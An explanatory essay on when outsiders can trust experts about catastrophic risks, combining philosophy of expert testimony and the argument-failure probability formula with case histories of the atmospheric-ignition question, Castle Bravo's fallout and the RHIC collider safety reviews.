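# Trusting experts about catastrophic risks, and when their record calls for independent scrutiny

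## What it means to trust an expert about a rare catastrophe

A catastrophic risk is a chance of irreversible harm on the scale of mass death or worse. Asteroids and natural pandemics pose such risks, and some human activities may too. In the 1940s physicists at Los Alamos asked whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and half a century later other physicists asked whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth. Most of these dangers are tail risks, which are very unlikely but would cause very great harm. Outsiders usually hear about a tail risk from specialists, who may offer a safety argument, a chain of theory, model and calculation meant to show that the catastrophe will not happen.

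The specialists best able to construct a safety argument often work on the project that creates the danger. Virologists know far more than outsiders about the viruses in their freezers, as do engineers about the advanced AI models they train. But their careers and budgets depend on the work going ahead. Whether outsiders can reasonably trust them is a question for epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, and part of the answer comes from elementary probability theory.

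### Why outsiders have to rely on experts

Much of the philosophical debate goes back to *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985). Hardwig describes a layperson who believes something because an expert does. The layperson has good reasons to think that the expert has good reasons, but has no evidence for the belief itself. Often the layperson could not gather that evidence, and might not understand it if the expert provided it. Hardwig still considers the belief rational. He argues that otherwise people would become less rational as their society learned more, and that anyone who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with crude and untested opinions.

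Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a 1983 particle-physics paper with 99 authors. Making and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, collecting the data took perhaps another 50, and five groups in different places then split the analysis. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. A layperson who asks one expert about another therefore still relies on trust, and has to trust more people.

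Hardwig argues that laypeople may raise objections but that it is usually rational for them to defer to experts, because only people with the relevant training can tell whether an objection is any good. He allows exceptions where the expert has an interest in the outcome, lies, refuses to admit a mistake, covers for colleagues or gives in to pressure from the field. Fellow experts can worry less about such motives because they can test the argument itself, but laypeople need to know who gains from the answer. When the people vouching for a dangerous project also run it, they have the kind of interest Hardwig describes, which is a reason to look further but not by itself a reason to disbelieve them.

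### Hazard, precautions and acceptable risk

One belief Hardwig admits to holding without evidence is that nuclear power plants are not safe "(enough)". The bracketed word matters because an engineer can know how often a cooling pump fails, but whether the plant is safe enough depends on how much risk people are willing to accept.

An outsider might trust an expert to understand a hazard, to take precautions against it, or to decide how much risk other people should bear. Good reasons to trust an expert with one of these are not automatically reasons to trust them with the others. A microbiologist may understand how a bacterium spreads and still forget to check an air filter. *Trust in Science* (Rolin, 2020) summarises later work in which Hardwig named four qualities of a trustworthy source: honesty, competence in the subject, conscientiousness, and the ability to assess one's own knowledge.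 Competence matters mainly for understanding the hazard and conscientiousness mainly for taking precautions, but none of the four qualities gives an expert the right to choose risks for others.

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, argues that scientists have no special expertise in the value judgements that enter into applied science, and that citizens may criticise them for the values they bring. The physicist Adrian Kent (2000), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, similarly complains that the people who run experimental facilities have let the acceptable level of catastrophic risk depend on the personal standards of whichever scientists they consult. Those standards may match neither public opinion nor the opinion of specialists in risk. He wants general agreement on acceptable limits in advance, and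 a debate that includes experts with no stake in the experiment.

The separation is not complete. Rolin reports an argument by the philosopher Torsten Wilholt that accepting any hypothesis means deciding that the remaining uncertainty is tolerable, given the consequences of an error. A scientist who calls an experiment "safe" has therefore already made a moral judgement, perhaps without noticing. A scientist who instead states a probability and the reasons for it leaves more of that judgement to the people who would bear the risk.

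### How a layperson can judge an expert

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thought that lay trust need not be as blind as Hardwig had made it look. He listed five kinds of evidence that a novice can use when experts disagree: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of their competence (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. Anderson later worked out tests that a citizen with a high-school education and web access can use. She asks whether a scientist is expert, honest and responsive to criticism, and then whether the trustworthy experts agree.

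A novice can rarely check the steps of a technical argument, but can sometimes see who answers objections. Anderson imagines a denier of evolution who asserts that no transitional fossils exist, hears a palaeontologist list a series of whale ancestors, and repeats the assertion unchanged. A listener who knows nothing about fossils can still notice that the denier hasn't replied. Anderson also counts it against scientists if they withhold data or methods without good reason, or go to the press before they go to their peers. This test is harder to apply to work on weapons or dangerous pathogens, where secrecy may be justified but still deprives outsiders of evidence.

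Agreement among experts can be weaker evidence than it looks. Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show that when expert X already believes a claim H, the agreement of expert Y adds support only under this condition:

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

Expert Y's agreement with expert X adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. Disciples who would agree with X regardless add none, however many there are. In *When experts disagree*, Coady rejects the general principle behind this argument but grants that counting the experts on each side is often a bad idea. Ten physicists who sign a safety report relying on the same calculation have not provided ten independent checks of it.

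Anderson ranks credentials from laypeople, through scientists in other fields, to active researchers and leaders in the field concerned. She advises laypeople to accept a consensus of trustworthy experts once one exists. This works well for her own case, climate change, where a survey of the peer-reviewed literature found no paper that rejected human-caused warming. Thousands of scientists work on major theories of that kind, but a new technology may have a few dozen specialists, many with the same employer. Anderson advises suspending judgement where no consensus exists, but an official who has to permit or forbid an experiment cannot do that for long.

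An expert's interests are often the easiest thing for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues that compared research on new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by non-profits, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Part of the gap could reflect which drugs companies choose to study, so the figures do not prove that funding biased the conclusions, but they are reason enough to want a second opinion from someone with no financial stake.

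Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that novices can use any of these tests where they most need them. In long-running disputes, both sides have fluent debaters and impressive credentials, and each accuses the other of bias. Judging whether a consensus is suitably independent takes detailed knowledge of how a field works. People then apply the tests in ways that merely extend the trust they already had. This is a serious objection to the hope that laypeople can pick the right side, but it has less force against using the tests to decide when to ask for a check. Someone with no opinion about the physics can still see that a safety argument's author would profit from its acceptance, and that nobody else has repeated the calculation. Choosing who should do the checking brings back some of Levy's difficulty.

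### Events without a track record

Goldman thinks that an expert's track record may be the novice's best evidence. His example is a prediction that Santa Fe will see an eclipse of the sun on 22 April 2130. Only someone with special knowledge can tell today whether it is true, but anyone there on the day can check by looking up. People who are repeatedly right about such things must know something that others do not.

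Prevention is harder to judge by its results. Levy observes that new brake pads that work well show that the mechanic can fit them, but not that the old ones needed replacing. A year without an accident looks much the same to outsiders whether the precautions were essential, were unnecessary, or were inadequate and people got lucky.

It is hard to check an expert's estimate of the risk of an event that has never happened, because each uneventful experiment provides so little evidence. Suppose an expert puts the risk of a disaster at one in a million per experiment and a critic puts it at one in a thousand. The probability of an uneventful experiment is 0.999999 if the expert is right and 0.999 if the critic is right, so observing one favours the expert by a factor of only 1.001. A thousand uneventful experiments favour the expert by a factor of about 2.7. If the disaster would kill everyone,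 nobody could ever record that the expert had been wrong.

Evidence then has to come from smaller events. If the method used to estimate the probability of an enormous disaster also gives probabilities for smaller, more common ones, outsiders can compare those with what has happened, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) recommend in *Probing the Improbable*. Lapses such as a leak, a skipped inspection or an alarm that someone switched off also provide evidence. They reveal little about the physics or biology of the worst case, but they are evidence about the people and routines that control the hazard. They bear on the worst case only so far as the same people and routines would have to prevent it. How much a lapse should count also depends on how often well-run organisations have similar lapses.

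Such a record may show complacency, carelessness or both. Complacency is having more confidence in safety than the evidence supports. Carelessness is failing to take or check precautions that the experts' own standards require. A laboratory can follow every rule in its manual and still be complacent if the manual overlooks a way for a virus to escape. Staff who are alarmed about the same virus can still be careless, for example by skipping tests they wrote into the manual themselves. In Hardwig's terms, complacent experts fail to assess their own knowledge, and careless experts lack conscientiousness.

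Outsiders can often establish carelessness by comparing a rulebook with an honest inspection log, which takes no advanced training. To detect complacency, they have to judge how much confidence the evidence warrants, which usually means examining the safety argument in detail. Outcomes don't settle either question, because careless people often avoid disaster, and disaster can strike people whose confidence was reasonable and whose precautions met every standard.

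### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues use probability theory to show that people can remain complacent about a risk even after an honest and competent assessment. Suppose a panel of scientists puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the panel's argument is sound. An argument failure, meaning a flaw that removes the argument's support for that figure, would leave the true risk unknown.

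Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Write P(X|A) for the probability of X given A, and ¬A for "not A". If the catastrophe happens, it happens either with a sound argument or with an unsound one. These possibilities exclude each other, so their probabilities add up to P(X). By the definition of conditional probability, the chance that X and A are both true is P(X|A) times P(A), and the same goes for ¬A. Hence

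P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|¬A)P(¬A).

The panel has supplied P(X|A), one in a billion. Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument looks very solid, with a one in a thousand chance of a flaw. They also suppose that the catastrophe would remain unlikely even then, again at one in a thousand. So

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶,

or just over one in a million, a thousand times the panel's figure. Nearly all of the total comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the catastrophe did occur, the odds would be about a thousand to one that the argument had been unsound.

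The result depends heavily on P(X|¬A), the number for which we have the least evidence. If it is one in a million rather than one in a thousand, the total falls to about two in a billion, close to the panel's figure. Many flawed arguments have true conclusions, so a flaw in an argument for safety is not itself a sign of danger. Anyone who uses the formula to raise an alarm therefore needs to explain how the catastrophe could happen if the argument failed. Ord and colleagues accept something like this for trivial acts. No one can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world, but without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel.

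One might object that a doubtful argument makes the risk more uncertain without making it higher, since the truth could as well lie below the panel's figure as above it. Rearranging the formula gives an answer:

P(X) − P(X|A) = P(¬A) × [P(X|¬A) − P(X|A)].

Correcting for a possible flaw in the argument raises the estimate whenever the catastrophe is more likely if the argument is unsound than if it is sound. Ord and colleagues concede that for an ordinary risk, the correction could raise or lower the estimate. But when P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe given a sound argument, is one in a billion, the estimate can hardly fall. If the chance of a flaw is one in a thousand, the correction can lower the estimate by at most one in a trillion, but could in principle raise it by nearly one in a thousand. By the same reasoning, the correction lowers estimates that are extremely close to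 certainty.

Ord and colleagues also apply the method to their own argument. If there is a 90% chance that their reasoning is wrong and the panel's figure should stand, the combined probability is still 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million.

To get a grip on P(A), they divide an argument into theory, model and calculation. Let T mean that the background theory is adequate, M that the model adequately represents the case at hand, and C that the calculations are correct. Then

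P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C),

provided that slips in calculation are independent of the other two. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was a failure of theory: he took no account of heat from radioactivity, which was still unknown. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 had an adequate theory, but their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7. They predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars probe to a failure of calculation, because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

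Ord and colleagues found no reliable statistics on how often such failures happen in risk assessments, so they borrowed from other fields. Cokol and colleagues had counted about 6 retractions per 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database in 2007. They estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Ord and colleagues also worked out from hospital studies of 2005 to 2008 that staff got the dose wrong in about 1–2% of cases. They suggest a rate of one mistake per thousand simple calculations for risk analysts, who probably do better because they have more time to check. At that rate, an argument with a hundred unchecked calculations would have nearly a 10% chance of containing at least one mistake.

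These figures are nearly twenty years old, and journals and hospitals may have changed how they catch errors since then. None of the figures measures exactly what the formula needs. Retraction rates understate serious flaws because some flaws are never noticed, while counts of arithmetical slips overstate them because many slips change nothing important. The evidence suggests that a failure rate of one in a thousand is unexceptional and one in a billion is absurdly low, but it cannot establish the rate for any particular safety argument.

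A separate argument for the same conclusion helps a great deal. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is one in a million. The chances can't be multiplied this way when the arguments share a theory or a data set, for much the same reason that Goldman's disciples add no support to their master's opinion.

### Bounds, estimates and expected deaths

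A published figure for a catastrophic risk may be an estimate or a risk bound. An estimate is somebody's judgement of the probability. A risk bound is a value that, according to some argument, the probability does not exceed. Kent explains that a typical bound comes from the absence of certain effects that observers should have seen if the risk were larger than some value p. The true risk could be anywhere below p, and may be zero. A critic who quotes a bound as the scientists' estimate exaggerates the danger, and a defender who takes any small-looking bound as proof of safety understates it. The argument for a bound can also be wrong, so the formula applies to bounds as well as estimates.

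Whether a bound is small enough depends on the stakes. A standard measure is expected deaths, the probability of an event multiplied by the number of people it would kill. Kent applied this measure to a bound of two in a hundred million, which one group of physicists had offered as reassurance about a collider. With six billion people alive at the time, that bound allowed up to 120 expected deaths. Revising a probability from one in a billion to one in a million would hardly matter for a single house fire, but the same revision to the panel's figure raises expected deaths from 8 to 8,000 in a population of eight billion.

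The expected number of deaths is a minimum measure of how bad a risk is. It leaves out the people who would never be born if humanity went extinct, and it ignores risk aversion, the view that a small chance of an enormous loss is worse than its average suggests. Ord and colleagues therefore treat a risk of destroying the Earth as at least as bad as the certain loss of the expected number of lives.

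## Whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere

According to Kent, atmospheric ignition seems to have been the first man-made global catastrophe that physicists seriously investigated. They feared that an atomic explosion might heat the surrounding air enough to fuse its nitrogen nuclei, and that the energy released would heat more air and spread the reaction around the planet. The same physicists were building the bomb in secret, so outsiders could not check their answer.

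### From Berkeley to the Trinity test

In the summer of 1942 a small group of theorists met in Berkeley, California, to discuss atomic bombs. One of them, Edward Teller, was already interested in a hydrogen bomb, in which the heat of an atomic explosion would make deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, fuse. He asked what the same heat would do to the nitrogen in the air. Hans Bethe, a fusion expert in the group, recalled the episode in a 1991 interview, whose transcript Horgan (2015) published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Bethe said he worked out whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react, and found it "incredibly unlikely". Teller soon accepted this, as did Robert Oppenheimer, who was about to become director of the Los Alamos laboratory.

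Before he heard Bethe's answer, Oppenheimer went to warn Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, report that the two men talked at Compton's holiday home on a Michigan lake. By Compton's own account, they concluded that ruling out the danger would take further experiments. Nobody measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse until some years after the war.

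Meanwhile, at Los Alamos, Teller gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, who had been at the Berkeley meeting, and the two reportedly wrote an unpublished report in 1943. In early calculations, the laboratory's theorists assumed that only the most energetic reaction would occur, and at the highest rate that theory allowed. At a temperature of 3 million electronvolts (3 MeV), or about 35 billion degrees Celsius, the reaction fell short of sustaining itself by a factor of 60. An atomic bomb would reach less than a hundredth of that temperature.

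The question still kept coming up. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* quotes a project scientist who complained that the danger "somehow got into a document that went to Washington". Every so often, someone in Washington would notice it and ask again.

The first atomic explosion, the Trinity test, took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. Bethe told Horgan that he had felt completely certain the air would not ignite. He worried instead that the initiator, a component he had helped design, might fail and spoil the test. Enrico Fermi offered bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire, which Bethe took as a joke to relieve the tension. The length of the flash so stunned James Conant, one of the project's leaders, that for a moment he thought the atmosphere had ignited.

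Three months later Teller wrote to Fermi that there was not the remotest possibility of a hydrogen bomb igniting the atmosphere. He added that the risk had been greater at Trinity, when their conclusions rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts". Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, so he had a motive to make it look safe by comparison. But he was right that the earlier conclusion was based on theory, not on any measurement of the reaction itself.

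### The calculation in LA-602

The fullest public version of the safety argument is LA-602, a once-secret Los Alamos report by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. It is dated 14 August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity. Readers of some accounts could think it came before the test. Kent describes it as the result of investigating a worry that predated the first tests, and Bethe recalled that Konopinski's "very good papers" had settled the question. Nobody can have relied on LA-602 at Trinity, though it probably preserves some of the wartime reasoning.

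The argument compares two rates. One is the rate at which fusion would supply energy to hot air. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller concentrated on nitrogen because the other main constituents of air have more stable nuclei. They assumed that every reaction would release 17.7 MeV, the yield when two nitrogen nuclei turn into a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle. The energy gained per nitrogen nucleus per second is then

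½ × N × ⟨σv⟩ × 17.7 MeV.

Here N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air, v is the speed at which two nuclei approach each other, and σ is the cross section, the effective target area that one nucleus presents to the other. The brackets mean an average over all the speeds at a given temperature, and the factor of one half is included because each reaction uses up two nuclei.

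The other rate is how fast the air loses energy to radiation. Hot nuclei pass some of their energy to electrons, which give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes. The "safety factor" is the rate of loss divided by the rate of gain. As long as it stays above one, the air cools faster than fusion can heat it and the reaction dies out.

Nobody knew the value of σ, so Konopinski, Marvin and Teller deliberately exaggerated the danger. They set σ at 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres), which is roughly the full geometrical size of the colliding nuclei. In experiments that fired other particles at nitrogen, the cross sections had peaked at about an eighth of a barn. In one version of the calculation, they used 2 barns even for slow nuclei, which electrical repulsion would in reality hold apart. They also assumed that the energy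 from each reaction stayed where it was released, although some would leak away. They checked whether steam from the oceans could increase the danger by adding hydrogen to the air, and found that it would not do so significantly.

Even on these assumptions, the air lost energy faster than it gained it at every temperature. But the margin narrowed as the temperature rose, because faster nuclei overcome their repulsion more often. Just above 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees, the safety factor fell to about 1.6, which Konopinski, Marvin and Teller called "disquieting". Heating enough air to that temperature would have required a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres, far larger than anything then planned. They argued that even such a bomb would not ignite the air, because X-rays leaving a large enough region of hot air would collide with electrons, pick up extra energy and carry it off,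 an effect Compton had discovered. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the summary, in which they conclude that this effect makes a chain reaction in air "impossible".

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" is less certain in its closing paragraphs. It says nitrogen fusion was "unreasonable to expect", but there was a remote chance that the air could burn in some more complicated way. Even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through its shock and radioactivity. The paper calls further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. These caveats show readers where the argument might fail, in its model of how burning spreads and in the missing measurements.

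### Compton's three in a million

The public learned of this in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in *The American Weekly*. By her account, he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had proved greater than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Horgan gives the limit as one in three million, which is nine times stricter than the figure in Buck's text. AI Impacts calculates that, with about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, Compton's limit comes to roughly 7,000 expected deaths.

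Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, repeated the number in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1975. Bethe replied that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

Kent cannot see how any meaningful calculation could have produced the figure. LA-602 contains no probability of catastrophe and nothing from which to derive one. When Kent asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head", and said it was far too large. Yet Compton apparently never corrected Buck, although the interview made him appear to have gambled with the human race. Compton lived for another three years and was still lecturing in the month before his death, so Kent infers that he probably did give Buck the figure.

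If so, the limit may have been sincere, but it is hard to believe that calculation had put the risk just below it. A safety factor of 60 means that energy losses are 60 times gains. Converting that to a probability requires an estimate of how likely the inputs are to be wrong by a factor of 60, and no surviving document contains one. Bethe's "impossible" has the same gap, because it describes the risk only if the argument is sound, whereas the argument-failure formula also accounts for the chance that it is not. That chance was probably very small, given how much the assumptions overstated the danger, but nobody at the time tried to estimate it. And if Buck reported Compton correctly, one physicist chose an acceptable risk on behalf of everyone on Earth, which is the practice that Kent wants to end.

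### Bridgman's objection and the later checks

In March 1946 the United States was preparing to explode an atomic bomb underwater at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Percy Bridgman, a physicist who won a Nobel Prize later that year for his work on high pressures, wrote to Bethe to ask whether the sea might ignite. Bridgman admitted he knew little nuclear physics. But he argued that even the best human mind "has not imagination enough to envisage what might happen" in entirely new territory, and that to an outsider the case for taking even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak". He seems to have feared the explosion less than the public's reaction if people learned that scientists had taken such a risk on flimsy evidence. He thought the public might turn against science altogether.

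Norris Bradbury, who had succeeded Oppenheimer at Los Alamos, forwarded Bridgman's views to General Leslie Groves, the head of the atomic bomb project. The views had no clear effect, and the underwater test that had worried Bridgman went ahead in July. The written argument, LA-602, followed in August, too late for the test. Bridgman may have prompted Konopinski, Marvin and Teller to write it, but there is no proof.

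Bridgman identified no mechanism that the specialists had overlooked, and they were right about the physics. But his complaint about the standard of argument was fair, and LA-602 partly supports it by acknowledging that its own argument lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee built an accelerator in the early 1950s to make the missing measurements. Wiescher and Langanke report that nitrogen nuclei fused less readily than Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had assumed. Because of secrecy, nobody told the experimenters directly why the government wanted the data. They therefore couldn't contribute to the debate about safety, but they also had no reason to shade their results to make the bomb look safe.

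Dudley's 1975 article led the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California to redo the calculations on a modern computer, as he had wanted. Weaver and Wood (1979), in *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves*, concluded that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could sustain a spreading nuclear detonation under any circumstances. They calculated that for an ocean to burn, its water would need about twenty times as much deuterium as the Earth's oceans contain, and the explosion that set it off would have to release as much energy as 20 million megatons of TNT. The largest bomb ever exploded, a Soviet device tested in 1961, released about 50 megatons. This was not fully independent scrutiny, because Livermore was a weapons laboratory and Wood was a protégé of Teller's. But together with the Oak Ridge measurements, it supplied much of the further work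 recommended in LA-602.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, designed at Los Alamos, on a reef at Bikini. The test, called Castle Bravo, was the largest explosion the country has ever set off. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* (2020) gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons and the actual yield as 15.

The usual explanation, which Ord and colleagues repeat, is that the designers overlooked lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium in the bomb's fuel. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive, they expected it to be almost inert. Instead, fast neutrons broke it into helium and tritium, an excellent fusion fuel. The explanation is plausible because physicists knew very little about this reaction. One of the first papers to estimate its rate came out on the day of the test, and its figure was about seven times too low.

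Two Los Alamos physicists, Bates and Chadwick, now call the explanation false. *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (2024) reports that modern simulations of Bravo show only a minor contribution from lithium-7. They asked colleagues at Livermore to run the problem on their own software, and the results were similar. They suspect some other fault in the original calculations, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme pressure, but think the real reason may never be fully understood. Their conclusion does not flatter their own laboratory, since it leaves the original error unexplained. It also means that weapons scientists repeated the wrong explanation for decades, even in internal documents.

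Fallout reached inhabited atolls within hours. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) reports that about 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation, and describes the emergency evacuations of Rongelap, Rongerik and Utirik. The fallout also reached American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died months later.

Many accounts, including Brookings' *Castle Bravo* (2014), blame the unexpected yield for the contamination of the atolls. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the atolls would have been contaminated even at the predicted yield, because the mushroom cloud would still have been enormous. A 7-megaton test later in the series produced a cloud 45 miles across within ten minutes. The actual yield of 15 megatons also did not exceed the upper limit that the designers had sent the task force for safety planning eleven days before the test.

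Kunkle and Ristvet also reject the story, first put out by the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, that the wind had shifted unexpectedly. At the heights that mattered most, the wind differed from the forecast by about 10 degrees, which was within the normal error but in the wrong direction. Kunkle worked at Los Alamos and Ristvet for the Defense Department, so they had some reason to defend the people who ran the test. But their account is more damning than the ones it replaces, because it implies that the islanders would have been in danger even if the bomb and the weather had behaved as expected.

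The planners had considered the people living nearby, but for security reasons. An early plan for the security zone around the test site would have cut the people of Rongelap off from an atoll where they fished and gathered breadfruit, and strict enforcement might have meant moving them away. The Navy decided they posed no security threat and redrew the boundary, so they stayed.

### Why the physicists did better on ignition

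The ignition problem was easier than the fallout problem in one respect. To rule out ignition, the physicists only had to show that energy losses exceeded gains, so they could choose pessimistic values for every uncertain number and check whether the conclusion still held. That approach would not have usefully predicted Bravo's yield, but the upper limit that the designers gave at the task force's request also held. The worst failure was in the precautions. Keeping fallout away from the islanders depended on winds, coral debris and the shape of the cloud, and the plan left too little room for an ordinary forecasting error.

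The physicists also had more at stake with ignition, which would have killed them and their families, whereas the fallout from Bikini landed mainly on people who had no say in the test. This may have affected how hard anyone looked for dangers, although nothing in the documents proves it.

Outsiders who trusted the test organisers to protect the islanders because they trusted the Los Alamos physicists on ignition would have made a serious mistake. It would also have been a mistake to conclude from Bravo that the atmosphere had been in danger. The prediction of Bravo's yield was off by a factor of a little over two, while the wartime calculation had a margin of 60 at temperatures no bomb could approach. An error as large as Bravo's could have eliminated the margin of 1.6 that LA-602 gives for still hotter air. At those temperatures, the case for safety depended on assumptions that exaggerated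 the danger, on extra energy losses from the Compton effect, and on the fact that nobody could build a bomb big enough to heat the air that much.

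## Whether particle colliders could destroy the Earth

A particle collider accelerates two beams to nearly the speed of light and smashes them together. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory, on Long Island in New York, was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would collide gold nuclei at record energies. The Los Alamos physicists had dealt with atmospheric ignition in secret, but the arguments about RHIC appeared in public before the machine started, and critics could check the calculations.

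Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, traces the scare to a letter in *Scientific American* about whether RHIC might create black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but he also mentioned a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that the collisions might produce strangelets, a new and stable form of matter. Although he called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", London's *Sunday Times* ran the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth". John Marburger, Brookhaven's director, asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the possible disasters.

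### Strangelets, vacuum decay and black holes

Ordinary nuclei contain up and down quarks. A strangelet would also contain many strange quarks, and some theorists think such matter might be more stable than ordinary nuclei. A positively charged strangelet would do no harm, because it would collect electrons and behave like an unusually heavy atom. A negatively charged one would attract and absorb a nearby nucleus, pick up electrons until its charge was negative again, and then absorb another nucleus. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) describes the end result as a ball with about the mass of the Earth and a radius of about 100 metres.

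Busza, Jaffe and colleagues listed four conditions for such a disaster in the report Marburger had asked for, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (1999). Strange matter must be stable in bulk, small lumps of it (strangelets) must last long enough to do damage, a collision must be able to make one, and the stable form must have a negative charge. They considered each condition unlikely. A strangelet would be far colder than the fireball of a collision, so it is hard to see how one could form there. Using data from an older Brookhaven accelerator, they estimated that a medium-sized strangelet would appear about once in 10⁴³ collisions, while RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ in ten years. But they wrote that if a dangerous strangelet did form, they knew of no barrier to its rapid growth.

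Vacuum decay would be worse. Physicists think of empty space as a medium that can exist in different states, much as water can be liquid or solid. If the present state is not the most stable, a violent enough disturbance might shift a small region into a more stable one. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

The remaining fear was that a collision would squeeze matter into a tiny black hole, which would then swallow the Earth. Busza and colleagues calculated that gravity at RHIC would be about 10²² times too weak to form a black hole. They also noted that existing colliders had already produced more energetic collisions between individual quarks and electrons. RHIC's total energy was higher only because a gold nucleus contains so many particles. If total energy determined the danger, they added, hitting a fastball would be far more dangerous than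 running RHIC.

### The cosmic-ray argument

Theory might be wrong, so physicists looked for evidence that did not depend on it. Cosmic rays are nuclei that fly through space, some with far more energy than any collider can provide. They have been striking each other and other matter for billions of years. If such collisions could start a catastrophe, one should have happened already.

Piet Hut and Martin Rees first used this argument in 1983, against the risk of vacuum decay. They counted the collisions in the region of the universe from which an expanding bubble could have reached the Earth by now. On Hut's figures, that region has had about 10⁴⁷ collisions between iron nuclei at RHIC's energies. Gold is much rarer than iron in cosmic rays, but even the gold collisions far outnumber those planned for RHIC.

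For strangelets, Busza and colleagues based their safety argument on the survival of the Moon, which has iron in its soil and no atmosphere to shield it. Cosmic-ray iron has hit lunar iron about 10²⁸ times without destroying the Moon. Dar and colleagues saw a gap in this argument. At RHIC the beams meet head-on at equal speeds, so a strangelet could emerge almost at rest. A cosmic ray that strikes the Moon hits a stationary target, so any strangelet would fly on at nearly the speed of light and probably break apart against the next nucleus. The Moon might therefore have survived because fast strangelets break apart, in which case its survival wouldn't show that slow ones made at RHIC would be safe.

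Dar and colleagues looked instead at rare head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would drift in interstellar gas until the gas formed a star. They would then convert the star to strange matter, releasing energy in an event that would resemble a supernova. A typical galaxy has no more than about five supernovae per thousand years, and astronomers would have noticed if strangelets were raising that rate by half. The chance of making a dangerous strangelet in one RHIC collision must therefore be below 10⁻¹⁹. At 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year for ten years, the total risk is below 2 × 10⁻⁸, or two in a hundred million.

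This argument has a gap too, as Busza and colleagues acknowledged in a revised version of their report. A strangelet might last long enough to come to rest in the collider's walls and start growing, yet decay long before a star could form around it. They thought such a particle highly contrived, but conceded that in the worst case there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the danger.

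### Whether the bounds were small enough

The first version of the report sounded more confident. It considered several assumptions about which natural collisions are a fair substitute for those at RHIC. It took the most favourable one very seriously, and said that two less favourable ones still left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent calculated the risk bounds these assumptions implied. The table shows his figures for both versions of the report, and the expected deaths that the revised bounds would allow in a population of six billion.

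| Natural collisions taken as equivalent to RHIC's | Bound, first version | Bound, revised version | Expected deaths allowed by revised bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, lower energy | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Heavy nuclei on iron, lower energy | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Iron on iron, RHIC energy | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |
| Heavy nuclei on iron, RHIC energy | none | none | no limit |

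An upper limit of one in 10,000 on the probability of destroying the Earth had thus been considered comfortable. The Moon's survival gives no reassurance under the conditions most like RHIC's, shown in the last row.

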